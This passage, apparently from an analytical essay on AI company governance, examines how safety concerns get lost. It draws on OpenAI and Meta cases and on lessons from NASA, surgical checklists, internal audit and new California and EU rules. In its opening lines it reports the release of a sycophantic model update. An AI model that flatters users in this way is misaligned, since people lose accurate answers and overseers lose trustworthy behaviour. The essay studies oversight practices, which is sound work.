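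A better test would be a case where someone raises a concern about a popular model without data to support it, and customers don't share the concern. The sycophantic update was such a case, and OpenAI released it. There is no public example since then of OpenAI withholding a popular model because a few testers felt uneasy, though such a decision might never become public.

### Rules that passed every review at Meta

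In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It classed romantic or sensual conversations with children as acceptable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said that the examples of such conversations were mistakes, inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

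At the fictional chatbot company, the danger to teenagers never reached the people with power. Meta's rules, however, went to people whose job was to notice such problems. If these reviewers read the passage and accepted it, Meta did not lose a reason. They either saw nothing wrong or decided that something else mattered more, and by the single-decider test the fault would lie in the company's values or judgement.

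Meta's explanation suggests instead that nobody had properly checked the examples. This can easily happen when several people review a long document. A lawyer may look only for legal risks and an engineer only for rules that are impossible to apply, each assuming that the ethicist is checking everything else, while the ethicist may be relying on the lawyer. Like the three reviewers who shared a summary, they would all have approved the document without any of them reading it thoroughly.

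Somebody wrote the passage deliberately, as guidance for the people who built and trained the chatbots, and they had to work with it. Most of them would probably have been appalled if a stranger talked to their own child this way. MacIntyre's power company executives also held views as parents that they did not bring to work.

Reuters could establish who had approved the document but not what each person had read or thought. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta had considered the matter with great care or each reviewer had trusted the others.

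Meta's decision rules scored 75%, among the better results in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. But the policy they assessed concerns catastrophic risks, not chatbot conversations with children, and a company with a good procedure for one kind of danger can still have a poor one for others.

### What former staff say

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

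Robinson was in a good position to know what OpenAI's staff had found and how much of it reached the published reports. But his verdict, "broken", is too general to show that somebody at OpenAI raised a concern that nobody weighed. Colleagues who stayed may disagree with him, though they may also have shares, friendships and careers to protect.

OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, which was some evidence for its reply. Both sides could be right, because a company may stop a release when a model clearly fails a test and still have a culture in which staff rarely mention smaller doubts.

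Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". He left for Anthropic, a competitor, in 2024, so he was not at OpenAI when it made the decisions of 2026.

### What outsiders cannot see

The public mostly hears about concerns that ended in a scandal, a lawsuit or a resignation. It usually doesn't hear about a concern if a tester reports dangerous advice and an engineer fixes it the next day, or if the company loses track of the concern and no harm follows.

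This makes it hard to judge companies by their known failures. Suppose the public learns of one in every 25 concerns a company loses. One company deals with 1,000 concerns a year and loses 50. Another deals with 100 and also loses 50. Each will have about two public failures a year, although the first loses 5% of its concerns and the second loses half.

The bodies with power to stop releases reveal little about how they use it. Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have a strong influence that outsiders can't see, if managers fix problems before it has to intervene, or it may have very little. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for sensitive information. Outsiders see only what the company publishes, parts of which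 it can redact.

Independent investigators have seen more, on terms the company helped to set. OpenAI chose the dates METR's investigation covered and could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators reported that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them in. They stood by their findings but said these worries had affected some of their drafting choices. In the comparison of safety frameworks, all 12 companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

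In November 2026 OpenAI began a trial in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that access in the trial appeared much more restricted.

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations will evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. These mostly concern the technology. To find out whether the company loses moral reasons, an assessor would also need to sample testers' concerns, including ones that led to no incident, and ask everyone who should have received them what they had read before the release.

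## Which organisational designs make concerns count

Suppose the chatbot company discovers that its committee never saw the tester's note, and wants to prevent a repeat. The right remedy depends on how the company loses reasons. A company whose summaries leave out warnings needs a different change from one whose managers hear warnings and overrule them without explanation. Most recommended designs come from industries where mistakes can kill people, such as aviation and medicine, and the evidence for them is uneven.

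### The power to stop

Stop authority is the power to halt a decision, rather than only advise against it. Before a rocket launch, the flight director asks each station whether it is "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. On Toyota's production lines, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop the line, and managers may not punish them for it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer both as models for AI companies. They write that nobody in the launch poll has to win the argument to hold the rocket.

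This helps people who have a concern but can't prove it, such as Boisjoly or the GPT-4o testers, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

Stop-work authority does not help when nobody recognises the danger. Transocean, which owned the rig at the Macondo well, had told its workers that any of them could stop an unsafe job. On the night of the explosion, the crew misread a pressure test, concluded that the well was sealed and carried on.

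Managers can also bypass a refusal. Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster project and was at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, so his superior in Utah signed and faxed it instead. A power to stop also achieves little if nobody dares to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They want companies to report whether anyone has ever used or tested each such power.

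The usual objection to vetoes is that they block good releases. In the earlier example, requiring three approvals held back more than a quarter of safe updates, and a company with hundreds of testers could hardly give each of them a permanent veto. Toyota limits delays by making most stops short or unnecessary. When a worker pulls the cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car leaves that section. The chatbot company could similarly let any tester hold a release for two days, after which a named manager would have to decide. If testers did this 20 times a year, the delays across all the company's products would total at most 40 days.

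### A named owner who has to answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each important decision to have one named owner. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. Challengers' pay and promotion must not depend on the decision. The public would learn the owner's name but not the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely.

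The owner also has to answer each warning in writing. A manager who had to answer the tester's note would have to read it, rather than rely on a slide that said "Testing: passed". An investigator could then tell whether she had weighed a concern or never seen it. But this works only if the note reaches her, so testers would need to send warnings straight to the owner, not through the chain of four summaries.

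In Sweden, senior judges publish an opinion on a bill before parliament votes. They cannot block the bill, but a government that ignores their opinion has to do so openly. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty such precedents and describe them as analogies, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work in AI companies. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

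Companies could easily make the record a formality by adding objections after the decision, when they can no longer change it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge. If a company answered 200 challenges in a year and changed nothing, its managers were probably writing replies without reconsidering the decisions.

A named owner can also become a scapegoat for a failure that many people caused. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge owners by how they decided rather than by the outcome. An owner who disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warnings would have a defence even if the release went badly.

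This may not reassure an owner who expects the public to look only at the outcome. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons and hospitals began to avoid very ill patients, and these patients did worse. Someone who personally answers for AI releases might likewise refuse anything that would be hard to defend, including a safer update with some known faults.

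### What NASA changed after Columbia

An owner can answer only the challenges that people raise, and staff whose salaries depend on a project may not raise many. NASA's safety staff still relied on projects for their salaries after Challenger. In 2003 the board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on every waiver and determine what counted as an anomaly.

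Before Challenger, the booster project's own managers had decided on waivers and anomalies.

In 2003 NASA created an Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists can investigate a problem independently of the project involved. It later gave engineering and safety staff their own chains of authority up to headquarters. People who disagree with a decision can now appeal it, as far as NASA's head if necessary.

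Early reviews were mixed. The consulting firm BST, which NASA hired to assess its culture, reported in 2004 that staff were committed to safety but that open communication was not yet normal. In 2005 a task group led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey found that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations the board wanted carried out before the next flight. The three it had not fully met included stopping foam from breaking off the fuel tank, and on the next flight a large piece broke off again. Seven members of the group added a statement complaining that some of the weaknesses behind the accident persisted, including a lack of rigour.

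A better test of the new structure came in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but did not fight the decision, because the astronauts could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

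One safe flight cannot show that Griffin was right. But unlike Aldrich and Moore in 1986, he had heard the objection from the people who held it, and everyone knew who had decided and why. Independent reporting lines can get a concern to the person in charge, who may still overrule it.

### Auditing the route a warning takes

NASA's reforms gave safety staff a route to senior leadership, but somebody also has to check that such routes work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a team that reports directly to the board of directors and examines how the company manages risk.

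The Three Lines Model is a common way to divide responsibility for risk. The people who make the product form the first line and manage its risks. Specialists in the second line help and challenge them. Internal auditors in the third line check both and take no part in the main work. A chief risk officer might tell the board that the risk is low, and the head of audit would tell it how far to trust that report. Without that audit, the board's part-time directors depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

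Auditors could read documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings to find out whether a company follows its safety policy or only ticks boxes. They could also sample testers' warnings, as the overseer described earlier would. If the chatbot company loses a fifth of its warnings, the chance that a sample of 20 includes at least one lost warning is

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%.

So even a small audit would probably reveal the problem, though perhaps too late to help the teenagers. It would miss any warning that nobody wrote down.

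Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He also warns that audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Wells Fargo had internal auditors while its staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. An investigation for the bank's board reported in 2017 that the auditors had generally found the controls on sales practices effective and had not looked for the root cause of the misconduct.

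AI companies would also have to decide how much technical information to give auditors, whether to employ them or bring them in from outside, and how often to run audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats these as trade-offs, since outside auditors are more independent but make it harder to keep information secure.

### Writing down every premise

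A safety case is a written argument that a product is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For the chatbot update, it might rest on these premises:

- Testers have read enough long conversations to find any common kind of harmful advice.
- The filters block the harmful advice that testers have found.
- The company will notice quickly if the filters fail.

The tester wrote that she has read only a few transcripts, which contradicts the first premise. The analyst's figures on teenagers show how much the second premise matters. A safety case can therefore combine parts of a reason that different units hold. It also makes missing evidence easier to see than a slide does.

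Setting out the premises can show that a company should be less sure of its conclusion than it is. If the conclusion depends on five independent premises and the company is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

Britain made companies write safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can fail badly when its writers assume from the start that what they are assessing is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

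A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they could not have written it otherwise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is no longer true when staff are in a hurry and AI can write a convincing document for them. The decision-maker may then approve an argument that nobody in the company has thought through.

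Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write down what they understand, what they don't understand, and any unease they cannot yet justify. Decision-makers would also have to show that they can explain the argument, predict what would happen in new circumstances, challenge the argument and revise it. Under this design, the GPT-4o testers could have recorded their vague worry. Barrett and colleagues worked out such statements for two scenarios, but have not yet tried their tests on real decision-makers.

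### Two studies of one checklist

The best evidence on whether paperwork changes behaviour comes from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. Before the first cut, staff introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient and the operation, and discuss what might go wrong. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each have a turn to raise concerns, so a nurse who knows that equipment is missing can say so without interrupting the surgeon.

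Two large studies of surgical safety checklists reached very different results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) covered hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered almost every hospital in the province that performed surgery.

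| | International study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Size before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the studies, because Ontario's results are compatible with at most about a 20% fall in the odds of death, whereas deaths in the international study fell by almost half.

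Most operations in Ontario did not require a hospital stay, and few patients died before the checklist was introduced, so there was less room for improvement than in the international study. In that study, deaths fell most clearly in the poorer hospitals. In the richer ones they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance. But complications in the richer hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, and there was no similar drop in Ontario, so wealth can't fully explain why the two studies had different results.

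The hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In the international study, each hospital had a local leader and the support of its managers, and the researchers visited, helped with training and told staff where they were falling short. The share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers measured rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Ontario's government planned to publish how often each hospital used the checklist. Most hospitals there ran an educational programme, but the government did not require team training.

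Ontario's hospitals soon reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Later evidence from elsewhere supports his doubt. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 45 operations in Copenhagen with video. Staff had recorded 89% of the checklist items as completed, but the video showed them saying only 47% of the items aloud. In one operation described in *Visual mapping of operating theatre team dynamics and communication*, someone filled in the form in silence.

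The international study may also have overestimated the checklist's benefits. It had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In Scotland, however, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% after hospitals adopted the checklist as part of a national safety programme, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement.

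The checklist probably does little unless it makes people talk rather than just tick boxes. Its effect also depends a good deal on senior people. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, discuss a study of 212 operations in Belgium in which more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist, and they argue that the surgeon's attitude influences how seriously everyone else takes it. If the chatbot company added a box marked "safety concerns discussed" to its release form, managers would soon learn to tick it whether or not anyone had discussed them. The discussion would be harder to fake if the tester were asked to speak at the meeting.

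### A protected way to disagree

A tester who is afraid of her manager may stay silent at a meeting even when invited to speak. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a channel for dissent in a possible US government project to build very advanced AI. The channel would have to resolve each concern, not just receive it. A representative could argue the case so that the person who raised the concern stayed anonymous.

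A special channel can also be much faster than the usual chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959 for urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. However, the system dealt with foreign threats, and its users were not accusing their own bosses.

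The evidence from companies is encouraging but indirect. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) that American companies whose staff reported more problems internally later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. More reports probably meant that staff trusted the system, not that these companies had more problems. But companies that staff trust may also be better run in other ways, which could explain the result.

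If only one person has read the long conversations, her manager will know who complained about them, even if the complaint is anonymous. To reach people who think their worry isn't solid enough to report, the company could also say that it wants to hear doubts even when they have no data, much as OpenAI did after GPT-4o.

### What the law now requires

California and the European Union have made some of these designs legal duties or formal commitments, mainly for catastrophic risks.

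California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest AI models and have annual revenues of more than $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

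The law also requires these companies to give certain staff an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must give monthly updates to anyone who reports a danger, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Warnings can therefore reach the board without passing through the usual summaries. However, the protections cover only employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so the dieting advice would almost certainly fall outside it. SB 53 also does not require a company to name who decides on a release or to give anyone the power to stop one.

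The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more detailed about internal roles. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may choose another way, and Meta declined to sign. Those that sign its chapter on safety agree to assign four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages the most serious risks |
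| Ownership | Managing those risks in practice |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the process is adequate |

These roles closely resemble the Three Lines Model, and an internal audit team could do much of the assurance. Companies must also explain to EU regulators why they consider a model's remaining risks acceptable, which is close to writing a safety case. They agree not to retaliate against staff who report concerns to the authorities. The deadline for a first report of a serious incident ranges from 2 days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some serious harms to health.

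The Code concentrates on four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company could comply with both the Code and SB 53 and still lose the tester's note, unless it chose to apply the same procedures to everyday harms.

### When ethics becomes somebody else's job

Many technology companies have dealt with everyday harms by hiring ethics staff. An ethics specialist could notice a reason that falls outside every other unit's task, as the dieting advice did. Critics worry that everyone else will then stop thinking about ethics.

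Field studies suggest that ethics staff often lack the power to carry out their responsibilities. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into AI product development. These staff struggled to get attention in companies that organised work around launches. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff needed to find out what other teams were doing. Those who raised problems took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

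*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, by Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues (2021), reports similar complaints from 26 practitioners in 19 organisations. Companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and it was frequently unclear who was accountable for the work.

The critics' worry also has some support. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many did not think it was their job to answer the questions in guidelines for responsible AI. They built parts that other people would combine into products, and thought somebody earlier or later in the process should deal with the possible harms. But this resulted from dividing the work, and the study doesn't show that hiring an ethics team made it worse. None of these studies compared similar companies with and without such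 a team.

In the experiments with AI agents, by contrast, a single safety lead often helped where shared responsibility did not. But that lead could change any part of the program, whereas ethics staff usually have to persuade a product team to make changes. This suggests that ethics staff should have authority over the finished product. Everyone else could keep the smaller duty of reporting what they notice.

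Checklists may help too. Michael Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed one for fairness in AI with 48 practitioners, and concluded that it could support individuals who had been raising the issue on their own. An employee who asks an awkward question because the checklist requires it looks less like a troublemaker. As in surgery, though, the benefit would disappear if people filled in the checklist without asking the questions.

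### Matching designs to losses

A company first has to find out how it loses reasons, perhaps by tracing a sample of old warnings, and can then choose from these designs:

| How the reason gets lost | Design that addresses it | Evidence | How the design fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| It falls outside every unit's task | A safety or ethics lead with authority over the whole product | Experiments with AI teams; interviews suggest that ethics staff often lack power | Everyone else stops looking, or the lead can only advise |
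| Different people hold its parts | A safety case, or a briefing at which everyone speaks | Mixed results for surgical checklists; no good trials of safety cases | People fill in the form without thinking or talking |
| Summaries drop the doubt | A direct route to the decision-maker, with internal audit to check it | Studies that link audit to better controls | Managers capture the auditors, or nobody wrote the warning down |
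| Staff depend on the project they check | Separate funding and reporting lines | NASA's experience after Columbia | Safety staff lose touch with the work, or leaders overrule them |
| People are afraid to speak | A protected channel that must resolve each concern | Fewer lawsuits and smaller fines where staff report more | Managers guess who complained |
| Someone raises a concern but can't prove it | Stop authority | Mostly examples from other industries | Nobody uses it, managers get round it, or it blocks good releases |
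| Managers go ahead without answering a warning | A named owner who must reply in writing | Mostly analogies | The owner becomes a scapegoat or decides defensively |
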